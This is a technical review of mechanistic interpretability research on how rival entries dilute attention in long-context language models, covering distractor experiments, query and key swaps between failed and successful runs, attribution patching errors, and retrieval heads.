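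The neutral text should be ordinary, visible words. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, padded multiple-choice questions to 4,096 tokens and found that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 57.5% with neutral text, close to its 59.1% with no padding, but only 36.0% with blank space. Masking the rivals, so that attention skips them but they still take up positions, is also unreliable. Du and colleagues used masked filler in 2025 to argue that length alone hurts performance. Liu reproduced their result on multiple-choice questions, but in a 32,000-token retrieval task, masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy at all. Masking creates long position gaps that were absent from the model's training.

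### How rivals dilute attention

Rivals can defeat a lookup without any of them outscoring the target. Suppose that $m$ rivals score within $D$ of the target, so that $s_j \geq s_t - D$ for each of them. Each then adds at least $e^{s_t - D}$ to the denominator of the softmax, and the target's share is at most

$$a_t \leq \frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{s_t} + m\,e^{s_t - D}} = \frac{1}{1 + m\,e^{-D}}$$

Bansal and colleagues call this effect score dilution. With $D = 5$, the target can receive 148 times as much attention as any one competing entry, but with 1,000 such entries its share of the total is still at most 0.13.

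If all $m$ rivals score exactly $D$ below the target, the retrieval margin is $D - \log m$, so to hold a share $a$ the target needs a lead of

$$D = \log m + \log \frac{a}{1-a}$$

For a share of 0.9 against 1,000 competing entries, the required gap is 6.9 + 2.2, or about 9.1. Against a million, it is 16.0. If the number of competing entries grows in proportion to context length, the gap must grow with the logarithm of that length. Bansal and colleagues show that in a context of $T$ tokens, a gap of $\log\frac{(T-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$ over every other token guarantees a share of at least $1-\varepsilon$.

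This is a worst-case requirement. Ten thousand tokens that each score 15 below the target together receive only about 0.3% of the attention, so competition depends on how many tokens score close to the target rather than on the total number of tokens.

In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) derive a condition that looks milder. If the rivals' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $N$ scores grows only as $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$, and the target's score must grow at least as fast. This is necessary but not enough, because the rivals' combined weight still grows in proportion to $N$. For a fixed spread, the gap must therefore eventually grow as $\log N$. With $\sigma = 1$ and 1,000 rivals, the highest rival score is around 3.7 by this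 formula, but the target needs about 7.4 to get even half the attention.

### Length against competition

Liu's main experiment compared attention with errors trial by trial. Each prompt contained one sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. Liu tested each prompt in four versions: with no other text, with neutral filler, with masked filler, and with sentences of the same form about nouns drawn at random from a list of 51. The last three versions had the same length and kept the sentence with the requested code in the same place.

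The five models had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. For each model, Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short prompt, then measured the average share of their attention that went to the evidence in every version. The loss was the drop in the log probability of the right code compared with the short prompt.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, the median loss was 0.004 with neutral numbers as filler, 1.20 with the same filler masked, and 4.76 with competing sentences. A loss of 4.76 means the right code became about 117 times less likely. Accuracy stayed at 96 to 100% with neutral filler from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but fell to 11 to 21% with competing sentences.

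Because the nouns were random, some competing sentences gave a different code for the same noun. The table separates prompts with and without such contradictions. For each group, it shows the fraction of the variation in loss explained by a simple fit on either the log of the inverse attention share or log length. It covers 126,473 trials at 512 to 2,048 tokens.

| Model | Mean loss, no contradiction | Mean loss, at least one | Explained by attention | Explained by length |
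|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.175 | 1.812 | 35% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.020 | 2.238 | 58% | 5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.022 | 1.381 | 41% | 7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.058 | 2.796 | 35% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.344 | 3.239 | 45% | 8% |

The attention share on the evidence was 0.51 to 0.77 in the short prompts and 0.17 to 0.31 among competing sentences. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. After accounting for attention, the number of contradictions explained at most another 4% of the variation. In the two models with results for the full range from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention still explained about a third of the variation, while length explained 2 to 3%.

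This is good evidence that neutral length has little effect on simple retrieval. It is weaker evidence about competition, because when two sentences give different codes for the river, the prompt doesn't show which one Liu counts as right. Splitting the probability evenly between two codes already produces a loss of 0.69, and splitting it between three produces 1.10. Qwen2.5-1.5B's losses were 1.37 and 2.24, about twice as large, so the model did worse than an even split, but much of the loss comes from the question having no determinate answer.

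In prompts without contradictions, accuracy was 97 to 100%, and attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variation in loss. Every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction, so the collapse at long lengths doesn't isolate the effect of look-alike sentences. Liu also notes that the evidence is predictive, not causal, because the experiment never changed the attention shares to test their effect on the answers.

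### Rivals that look relevant

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, avoided contradictions by using hard distractors, which are passages on the question's topic that do not contain the answer. They kept the length fixed and varied the proportion of hard distractors among easier text. Most of the accuracy loss occurred while that proportion was still low. On one set of questions at 128,000 tokens, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total accuracy loss came with the first 10% of hard distractors.

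They measured the score gaps in Llama-3.1-8B's retrieval heads, the few heads that attend most to the passage with the answer. That passage scored about 7 to 10 higher than easy filler but only 2 to 3 higher than hard distractors. At a gap of 2.5, 12 rival tokens together draw as much attention as one target token. At a gap of 8.5, it takes about 4,900. On average, a hard token received about 340 times as much attention as an easy one, so if hard distractors make up a tenth of the filler, they receive 97% of the attention that goes to filler. These figures are rough because the gaps are averages over whole passages, and the softmax gives disproportionate weight to the highest-scoring tokens within each passage.

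A second experiment fits this account less well. Starting from 131,000 tokens, Gao and colleagues removed either hard distractors or random Wikipedia passages. As the context shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose about equally in both cases, even though removing random passages left all of the roughly 26,000 tokens of hard distractors in place. If hard distractors were the whole problem, removing random passages should have helped very little. Either random passages compete more than repeated filler does, or length itself lowers accuracy in this task.

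Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, kept the number and length of passages fixed. They gave two small models one passage with the answer and 19 close rivals, then replaced 15 of the rivals with less relevant passages from the same collection. Phi-2 gave exactly correct answers 52.5% of the time with the right passage alone, 24.5% with all 19 close rivals, and 30.5% after the replacement. Competition therefore lowered accuracy independently of context length, but the replacement recovered only about a fifth of the loss. The four remaining rivals could account for much of the rest, given how much damage the first few do in Gao and colleagues' experiments. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the replacement raised accuracy by 4.5 points with 50-word passages and did not raise it with 80-word passages.

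For models available only through an interface, researchers have to rely on the models' answers. Ghaffari and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 300 records and asked about one of them. Both models answered correctly every time when the other records were about unrelated objects. When every record had the same form but named a different character, Claude's accuracy fell to 89% and GPT-4.1's to 97%. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, and about a third of Claude's calls had failed for technical reasons.

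They also tested removing rivals, on 100 questions that each needed two passages. At 512,000 tokens, a keyword search cut about 3,700 passages to 16. When the search kept both needed passages, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 60 to 71%, but it dropped at least one of them in 21% of cases. Across all questions, accuracy was nearly unchanged (57 and 59%). Anyone who removes rivals therefore has to repeat the presence check afterwards.

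Without attention scores, experiments like these can show that competing entries affect the answer, but not how. GPT-4.1 cited the right record every time in the 300-record test, even when its answer was wrong, so its errors may have arisen after the lookup. In another test, every wrong answer from GPT-4o was one of the planted decoys. GPT-4o therefore didn't invent these answers, but a vague query, similar keys or a bad choice among the retrieved values could have caused the errors.

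Ghaffari and colleagues also examined the internals of smaller models, but one of their most striking results has a simpler explanation. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 100% to 67%, 33% and 7% when one, two and five of the 50 filler sentences matched the evidence word for word except for the numeric code. Guessing evenly among the codes would give 50%, 33% and 17%, and with only 15 trials per condition, the results are compatible with guessing.

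### Is dilution a query fault or a key fault?

Dilution depends on the gap between the target's score and each rival's, which involves both sides:

$$s_t - s_j = \frac{q \cdot (k_t - k_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Doubling the query doubles the gap between the target's score and each rival's, and so does doubling the differences between the target's key and the rivals' keys. With 1,000 rivals that each score 5 below the target, either change raises the target's share of attention from 0.13 to 0.96. Training only the query matrices can therefore help whether the problem was in the query or the keys, and removing the rivals can help even if both were fine.

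It is more informative to compare the gaps in the failed run with those in a successful run that has fewer rivals. If the gap is 5 in both, going from 10 rivals to 1,000 lowers the target's share of attention from 0.94 to 0.13 without any change in the query or the target's key, so the number of rivals caused the failure. If the gap has shrunk, the query or the keys have changed as well, perhaps because the rivals disturbed earlier lookups, and only a swap can show which side is responsible.

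## Swapping queries and keys between a failed run and a successful one

To find out whether the query or the keys caused a failure, a researcher copies one of them at a time from a successful run into the failed one and checks whether the answer improves. This requires access to the model's internal vectors, so outsiders can do it only with models whose weights are public.

### The procedure

Suppose a prompt gives Ben's locker code as 17, later changes it to 42, and then asks for it, but the model answers 17. If the first line names Dan instead of Ben, the model answers 42. These two prompts are a matched pair. The entry with 42 is the target, and the entry with 17 is the rival.

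1. Build many such pairs, and keep those in which the model fails on one prompt and succeeds on the other. Both prompts need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other.
2. Divide the pairs into three sets: one for choosing attention heads, one for deciding how many heads to use, and one for the results.
3. Run both prompts and save the queries, keys and answer scores.
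4. Rerun the failed prompt with the successful run's query at the reading position, and leave the keys alone.
5. Restore the original query and replace the target's key, then the rival's key, then both.
6. Calculate the recovery for each swap.
7. Repeat the swaps with random heads from the same layers, and once more with vectors from the failed run itself.

Swapping vectors in random heads measures how much any similar disturbance would change the answer. Copying the failed run's own vectors back into it should change nothing, so if the answer changes, the code has a bug.

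To calculate recovery, let $g$ be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. Recovery is the percentage of the difference between the two runs that a swap restores:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{g_{\text{swapped}} - g_{\text{failed}}}{g_{\text{successful}} - g_{\text{failed}}}$$

If $g$ is −2 in the failed run and 3 in the successful run, a swap that raises the failed run's $g$ to 0.46 has a recovery of 49.2%, and the right answer scores higher than the wrong one. If the two runs had started at −3 and 2, the same recovery would give −0.54, and the model would still answer wrongly. Recovery therefore differs from the percentage of answers that a swap repairs, and it is best to report both. A negative recovery means the swap moved the model further towards the wrong answer.

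It also helps to design the pairs so that each possible effect of a swap produces a different answer. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. Each image had four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and the prompt asked for the letter inside a particular shape, such as the star. The two runs in a pair had different images and asked about different shapes. Swapping the queries of eight heads made the model look for the other run's shape in its own image in 81.0% of cases. Swapping the keys of eight heads made it look for its own shape in the other image's layout in 83.1%. Swapping both made it choose the other run's panel in 95.0%. Both original runs gave correct answers, so the experiment doesn't diagnose a failure, but it shows that swaps can cleanly separate the effects of queries from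 those of keys.

The researchers tested all 1,152 heads one at a time on 200 pairs, used 100 more to decide how many heads to swap together, and measured the final effect on another 500. Choosing and testing heads on the same examples will overstate their effect. In one experiment in *When Context Changes*, this inflated the proportion of corrected errors by 6.4 percentage points.

### Choices that change the result

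In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, a query copied after the rotation keeps its original position, while one copied before the rotation gets the position it is copied to. The choice makes no difference if the matched prompts line up token by token, as in the vision-language study.

A difference in prompt length can greatly change the result of a swap. *When Context Changes* gives an example with one pair of coordinates whose rotation repeats every ten tokens. A current value one token back gets about six times as much attention as an old value five tokens back. Moving both values five tokens further back reverses the ratio. Copying an already rotated query from a prompt that is five tokens longer would have the same effect, and an investigator could mistake it for a difference in the query's content.

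In Qwen3-VL-8B, four query heads share each set of keys, so overwriting a stored key changes it for all four. Gandikota and colleagues left the stored keys alone and recalculated one head's scores from its own query and the other run's keys, so the other three heads still used the original keys. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares models with and without shared keys, and its swapping code handles both types explicitly.

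An overwritten key also affects every later token that attends to it. In the example with Ben's codes, tokens between "17" and the question might pick up different information and pass it on to the reading position. The recalculation in the vision-language study avoided this too, because it applied at only one token.

Swapping keys in several layers can also change the queries, because later queries depend on what earlier layers retrieved. The researcher has to restore the original queries to keep them fixed. In the vision-language study, swapping the outputs of 16 heads that locate the requested shape changed the model's choice of panel in 85.9% of cases. Restoring the original queries in 32 later heads, which read the letter, preserved the original answer in 98.4% of cases.

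A single head may show little effect because other heads supply the same information. When Gandikota and colleagues prevented those 32 heads from attending to the image, the model still gave the right letter 88.2% of the time, because earlier tokens in the prompt also carried information from the image. Blocking both routes reduced this to 2.6%. A weak result from one head therefore doesn't prove that its query was sound.

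### Finding the heads that retrieve

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, developed the standard way to find heads that retrieve information. They put a sentence, the "needle", into a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. A head counts as copying a token if the token it attends to most is in the needle and the model writes that token next. Its retrieval score is the proportion of the needle's tokens that it copies, averaged over about 600 tests. Only 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Masking the top 50 or so reduced needle-test accuracy to below 50% in every model, while masking random heads reduced it much less.

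This score detects only word-for-word copying. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measured each head's attention from the question to the passages that contain the answer, using 70 realistic questions about long conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B, only eight of the top 32 heads by this measure were also among the top 32 copying heads. Masking the heads they identified caused almost complete failure even on the needle test, where masking the copying heads had a much smaller effect.

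Which heads to swap depends on the task, because finding a unique entry is a different job from choosing among several that match. *When Context Changes* ranked the heads of Qwen2.5-7B twice, first by how well they copied a value assigned only once, then by how strongly they favored the latest of several assignments. Only two of the top eight heads in the second ranking were among the top 16 in the first, and the correlation between the full rankings was −0.02. An investigator who used a needle test to choose heads for Ben's outdated code could easily swap the wrong ones.

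*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) selected heads separately for each task and tested them on different inputs. On a task that asked for a record by its place in a list, zeroing 128 selected heads reduced a Qwen model's accuracy to 10.9%, while zeroing 128 random heads left it at 98.1%. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the set of active heads also changes from one generated token to the next, and that other heads can't replace them at a given step. The researcher should therefore choose heads at the point in the answer where the failure occurs.

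Selecting heads by their attention patterns can miss the ones that most affect the answer. In the vision-language study, swapping the queries of 32 heads chosen by the effect of a swap redirected 74.0% of answers. Swapping the queries of 100 heads that earlier work had chosen by attention patterns redirected 64.2%.

### Errors in fast approximations

Exact swaps need a new run for every vector tested. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion individual neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all possible swaps from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $M(a)$ is the answer score as a function of some internal vector $a$, and $a'$ is the replacement, it uses the gradient of the score to approximate the true effect:

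$$M(a') - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot (a' - a)$$

The approximation assumes that the initial rate of change stays constant, which is often badly wrong for queries and keys. Suppose the target scores 6 below its only rival and a swap lifts it to 6 above. Its attention share rises from 0.25% to 99.75%, an increase of 99.5 percentage points. But the softmax is almost flat at the start, where each extra point of score adds only about 0.25 percentage points, so the gradient predicts an increase of only 3 percentage points for the 12-point change in score. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small share $a$ becomes large only after the score has changed by about $\log(1/a)$, which is 6 in this example.

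Kramár and colleagues correct this by combining the new query with the old keys, or the reverse, and recalculating the softmax exactly. They use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together adds less compute than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in finding important components that the simple estimate had missed.

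They also found errors due to cancellation. If a component adds 10 to the answer score directly and subtracts 9.5 through later layers, its true effect is 0.5. A 5% error in the second number can reduce the estimate to 0.025. To address this, they repeat the estimate with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, which breaks up the cancellation.

Besides softmax saturation, the later network's response to a swap can also make the estimate wrong. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that this response was the main source of error and that the curvature at the swapped component didn't predict it. For the five most important components in each of 14 combinations of model and task, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too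 small. They studied head outputs and neurons, not separate queries and keys, which feed straight into the softmax, so their result doesn't make the softmax correction unnecessary.

Their own correction adds a second-order term:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(a'-a)^\top H\,(a'-a)$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the answer score. The size of this term relative to the first estimate also flags components that need an exact check. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the error from 20% to 8% on a task about names, but only from 53% to 51% on factual questions. In Pythia-410M, on the names task, it increased the error from 22% to 47%, because the swap changed the vectors too much for a single second-order step. Splitting the change into five steps brought the error down to 18%.

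The size of the errors varies greatly between components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relation between estimated and exact effects ($R^2$ = 0.27), with the estimates about twice as large as they should be on average. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, and it uses a few exact swaps to correct the other estimates. For diagnosing a lookup, approximations are useful mainly for shortlisting heads, since exact swaps take little compute when there is one query and a few entries to test.

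### Models that answer with an outdated value

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues applied most of the procedure to a problem much like Ben's two codes. Their simplest prompts assigned a variable several values one after another, separated by unrelated lines, and asked for its current value. In prompts of 80 lines, Qwen2.5-7B was right 70% of the time with two old values and 38% with eight. Without old values, it was nearly perfect at the same lengths. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable.

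Guo and colleagues also wrote 1,200 conversations in which a user changes preferences about meals, music or ways of learning. Qwen gave the current preference in 471 and an old one in 589. Half the conversations contained a later remark that the user was "still thinking about" an old choice, which a reader could take as a change of mind. Qwen gave 507 of its 589 old answers in these conversations. When the remark was reworded to say that the choice was no longer current, the rate of old answers in this half fell from 85% to 26%, so the original conversations exaggerated a real problem.

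A linear probe was trained on the final layer's residual stream, at the position where the answer begins, to predict which of 21 values was current. When the model answered with an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen and 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, both far above the range for shuffled labels. In both models, the probe did about 7 percentage points worse on failures than on successes of similar length, so the failures involved some loss of information, but far too little to explain the wrong answers.

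Qwen's heads gave old values a larger share of their combined attention to old and current values when the model failed than when it succeeded, a difference of 19.4 percentage points. In Llama the difference was 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. The two models may therefore fail in different ways.

### What the swaps found in Qwen

Guo and colleagues ran the swaps on the simple prompts, which contain no ambiguous remarks. They used 120 matched pairs, and the two prompts in each pair differ only in the variable names of the earlier assignments. The table shows the recovery for each swap in Qwen2.5-7B.

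| Part taken from the successful run | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Keys of old values | 49.2% |
| Key of the current value | −21.3% |
| Keys of all these values | 11.1% |
| Final query | 11.2% |
| Residual stream, early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Residual stream, late layers | 78.1% |

Swapping the old values' keys restored more than four times as much as swapping the query. A weak target key was already ruled out, so the main cause in the matching step is competition from the old values' keys.

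The result is less clear-cut than this comparison suggests, because replacing all the keys restored no more than replacing the query. One likely reason is that the current value's key matched better in the failed run than in the successful one, so replacing every key discarded that advantage. But the swaps must also interact, because replacing the old and current keys separately recovered 27.9% in total, while replacing them together recovered 11.1%. Guo and colleagues don't report swapping the query and the old keys together, which could have shown whether the unexplained half of the failure depended on both.

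The choice of pairs also favours key-based explanations, because a query that was poor from the start can be equally poor in both runs.

The 78.1% recovery from late layers does little to show whether the query or the keys were at fault, because replacing a late vector can insert the right answer directly. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that 90% of the effect of swapping a whole residual-stream vector remained with all attention weights held fixed.

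### Individual heads in Pythia

Pythia-160M is small enough to test every head. Guo and colleagues found 96 suitable pairs, ranked the 144 heads on 43 of them and used the other 53 for testing. Replacing the outputs of 12 heads had 81% of the effect of replacing all 144.

Two of the most important heads, both in layer 8, show how a lookup goes wrong. The score margin in the table is the current value's score minus the highest score of any old value. The value margin measures how strongly the current entry's value vector favours the right answer, regardless of how much attention the entry receives.

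| | Head 10, correct | Head 10, old value | Head 2, correct | Head 2, old value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score margin | 1.70 | −0.26 | 1.86 | −6.31 |
| Attention to current value | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Value margin | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In both heads, the value margin hardly changed while the score margin turned negative. The current entry still held the right content, but the heads attended to it less. In head 10, the current value nearly tied with the strongest old value on average, while in head 2 it fell far behind it.

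Swapping queries and keys separately suggested that the keys were at fault in head 2. Swapping the query produced less recovery than swapping the keys, and the difference (query minus keys) had a 95% interval from −1.62 to −1.00, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. For head 10, which contributed more to recovery than any other single head, the interval ran from −2.40 to 4.53, so the data don't show whether the query or the keys were at fault.

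The key-side result for head 2 also held up when the researchers traced it to earlier components. Replacing the contributions of 12 of these components, mostly attention heads, to the head's keys closed 75% of the gap in the final answer scores, compared with 6% for random components from the same layers. In another test, removing the heads that most favoured old values corrected 38.4% of errors, while removing random sets of heads corrected 8.7% on average. The middle 95% of random sets corrected 1 to 30% of errors, so some did almost as well as the selected heads.

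### A repair that does not last

Guo and colleagues also tested in Pythia-160M whether a repair made at the update would still work after the rest of the conversation. They copied the key at the new value from a successful run into the failed one. This corrected 93% of failures when the question came immediately after the update, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came first. Copying the query formed at the update instead of the key corrected 77% and 6%, respectively. Swaps with the failed run's own vectors corrected none.

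The model forms that query at the update's own token, while it is still reading, and forms a different one when it answers. The first query's success therefore doesn't show that the final query was at fault. Of 121 failures, 39 favoured the old value as soon as the model had read the update, and 82 did so only after later text. Over that later text, the probe's average probability for the current value fell from 81% to 35%. Repairing a single key can't stop later mentions of the old value from adding competing keys.

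### Correcting the answer with an attention bias

Another experiment changed the attention scores directly. A program with hand-written rules found the current and old values in each conversation. In selected heads, at the last position of the prompt, Guo and colleagues then added a bias $\beta$ to the current value's scores and subtracted it from the old values':

$$s'_{\text{current}} = s_{\text{current}} + \beta, \qquad s'_{\text{old}} = s_{\text{old}} - \beta$$

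This multiplies the ratio of attention on the current value to attention on old ones by $e^{2\beta}$. An adaptive version chose $\beta$ separately for each head and prompt to reach a target ratio, which was about 55 to 1 in most models. To reach that ratio, a head with 40% of its attention on the current value and 60% on old ones would need a $\beta$ of about 2.2.

The table compares accuracy on 960 conversations with no correction, with the bias, and with a reminder of the current value added to the prompt before the question. The last two models used a fixed bias.

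| Model | No correction | Attention bias | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 93% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41% | 42% | 99% |

The bias preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already right. Applying it at random positions had almost no effect, applying the adaptive version in random heads lowered accuracy on average, and reversing it lowered accuracy in every model. The selected heads evidently influence the answer, and redirecting their attention is enough to correct most errors in five of the seven models.

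That doesn't identify the original cause, because adding to the current value's scores can compensate for a poor query as well as for strong rivals. The correction also depends on a program that already has the answer. It was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest evidence about keys, where it repaired 208 of 487 old-value errors. The calibration and test conversations used the same variables, values and templates, so the results may not carry over to freer text.

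### Failures on long logs

Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since replaced, on logs from a simulated warehouse and a software build system. Sixteen slots each held an item, and 2,048 logged operations moved items between them. Some operations were cancelled or applied only to a test area. Given the full log and the rules, the models had to say which item was now in a given slot. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 18, and in 9 more it reached its output limit before answering. Both models were right in all 40 cases when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots.

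All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier. This is weak evidence that old values drew more attention than the current one. Items moved so often that almost any of the 16 would have been in the slot at some point, so a random wrong answer would usually name an earlier item too. In one case, Opus correctly traced an item backwards through 210 moves before it misread the order of slots in a single operation, an error that could have arisen in many ways.

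These stronger reasoning models had much less trouble with simple updates. When the same variable had 256 old values, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 test questions correctly. The older GPT-4o gave an old value for 32 of them, even when it reasoned briefly first.

The evidence that competing keys are mainly responsible comes from Qwen2.5-7B and one head of Pythia-160M, on prompts that assign the same variable repeatedly. Attention and key matching also shifted towards old values in all five models for which Guo and colleagues had reliable comparisons, but this happened even when the answers were right. The shift may be a common weakness that causes errors only when the competition is strong enough. Nobody has swapped queries or keys on the long logs, where a model could fail by looking up the wrong operation, losing track of an intermediate result, or misapplying a rule.

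## Tracing how the query was built

To show that a query contained the wrong information, an investigator has to know what a good query would have contained and which parts of the network would have supplied that information. Most of the evidence comes from swaps between two prompts that the model answers correctly.

### A query that finds the fruit in any list

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-70B picks an item from a list. A typical prompt lists "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", asks for the fruit and ends with "Answer:". At the final colon, certain heads in the middle layers attend mostly to "Peach". The researchers saved these heads' queries and inserted them into a run with a different list and a question asking for the vehicle. The heads' attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list, and the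 model usually named that fruit. The researchers call these filter heads, after the filter function in programming, which keeps the items in a list that pass a test.

Changing one head's query often didn't change the answer, because the other heads kept selecting the vehicle. The researchers therefore gave every head an on-off switch for the swap and trained the switches together. Training raised the score of the fruit in the new list, lowered the scores of the other items, and penalised each extra head. It selected 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total.

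The causality score in the next table is the proportion of tests in which the swapped queries made the model rank the item that fitted the first prompt's question above every other item in the new list. The researchers chose the 79 heads using questions about types of object, then tested them on other questions.

| What the question asks for | Causality score |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 |
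| Person's profession | 0.836 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 |
| Word that rhymes | 0.041 |

The tests included only questions that the model answered correctly, so the model must find rhymes in some other way. If it failed a rhyme question, swapping these heads' queries would fix almost nothing, whether or not a bad query caused the failure.

A query from a "find the fruit" prompt might contain that prompt's answer, say "plum", and match "peach" only because plums and peaches are similar. To rule this out, Sen Sharma and colleagues took queries from prompts that asked for a fruit but had none in the list. The score was still 0.80, so the query contains the criterion itself. They also added the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle". In 65% of tests, the summed query selected the one item in a new list that was either a fruit or a vehicle.

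The queries also contain some information about the position of the first prompt's answer, such as second in the list. When a swap failed, the model sometimes chose the item in that same position. Averaging the queries from several versions of the first prompt, each with the answer in a different position, removed much of this positional information and raised the scores by 7 to 10 percentage points. When swapping a query between a failed and a successful run, it therefore helps to keep the target in the same position or to average in this way.

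The criterion otherwise depends little on wording. In Gemma-27B, where the score for types of object was 0.824, queries moved between English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai prompts scored between 0.76 and 0.85. Queries moved between single-line and bulleted lists scored at least 0.80. A successful prompt in a different format can therefore supply a usable query, although a closely matched prompt leaves fewer other explanations for the result.

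The heads matter in normal operation too. When the researchers let the 79 heads attend only to the start of the text, Llama-70B's accuracy on these questions fell from 100% to 22.5%, while restricting 79 random heads in the same way left it at 99.6%. On a task that involved counting the vehicles in a list, restricting the 64 heads selected for it reduced accuracy only to 89.8%, so the model must count largely by other means.

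In a further test, the researchers swapped in the "fruit" query and then exchanged the fruit's key with that of an unrelated item. The model chose the unrelated item in 78% of tests. The keys evidently contain the items' properties, so even a perfect query for "Chinese" can't match Jet Li's key if that key lacks his nationality. Missing properties may be why nationality and landmark questions scored lower. Adding "Recall the nationality of these people:" before the list raised the nationality score from 0.504 to 0.625. That suggests weak keys, though the added sentence could also have changed the queries.

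### When the question comes first

All these results are for prompts with the question after the list. Llama-70B is just as accurate (99.3%) when the question comes before the list, but the query swaps largely stop working. The table shows Gemma-27B's causality scores by question position.

| Prompt that supplied the query | Swapped into a question-last prompt | Swapped into a question-first prompt |
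|---|---|---|
| Question last | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Question first | 0.190 | 0.055 |

This is because an item's key can't depend on a later question. When the question comes last, the model has to apply the criterion at the end, through the query. When the question comes first, the model can check whether a peach is a fruit while it processes "Peach", and add a mark to the residual stream at that token. The final query then only has to match the mark, since the model has done much of the checking in the items' vectors, from which it computes their keys. A query from a question-first prompt therefore contains less of the criterion, which fits its low score even in a question-last prompt.

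Sen Sharma and colleagues tested for such marks in Llama-70B by replacing the vectors at every item with vectors for the same word from neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46% with the question first but stayed at 96% with the question last. They also gave one wrong item a false mark by taking its vectors from a prompt whose question it satisfied, while taking the other items' vectors from prompts whose questions they did not satisfy. The model consistently chose the falsely marked item when the question came first, but the change had almost no effect when the question came last.

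These replacements changed the items' keys and values together, so they don't prove that the mark works through the key alone. The 46% accuracy is also well above chance for a list of five or six items, so the model must still be able to apply some of the criterion at the end.

Question placement therefore affects how to interpret a swap result. Suppose the question comes before the items, and the model marks the wrong item while processing them. Restoring the items' keys repairs the answer and restoring the final query does not, so the fault is on the key side at the reading position. But a bad query at the item's own token, used when the model attended back to the question, could have caused the wrong mark. To check, the investigator has to repeat the swaps with that token as the reading position.

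### Pointers and addresses

A query can also find an entry without describing its contents. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B short stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one, Bob pours beer, then Carla pours coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes her container holds.

The model appears to number the characters, the containers and the drinks by order of appearance. It then copies a number to two places. One copy, the address, goes to the token that holds the needed information, where it helps form the key. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the reading position, where it helps form the query. The pointer matches the address because both come from the same source. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The model uses two lookbacks in a row to answer the question about Carla.

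| | First lookback | Second lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer in the query | Second character, second container | Second drink |
| Address in the key | Second character, second container | Second drink |
| What attention passes on | "Second drink" | "Coffee" |

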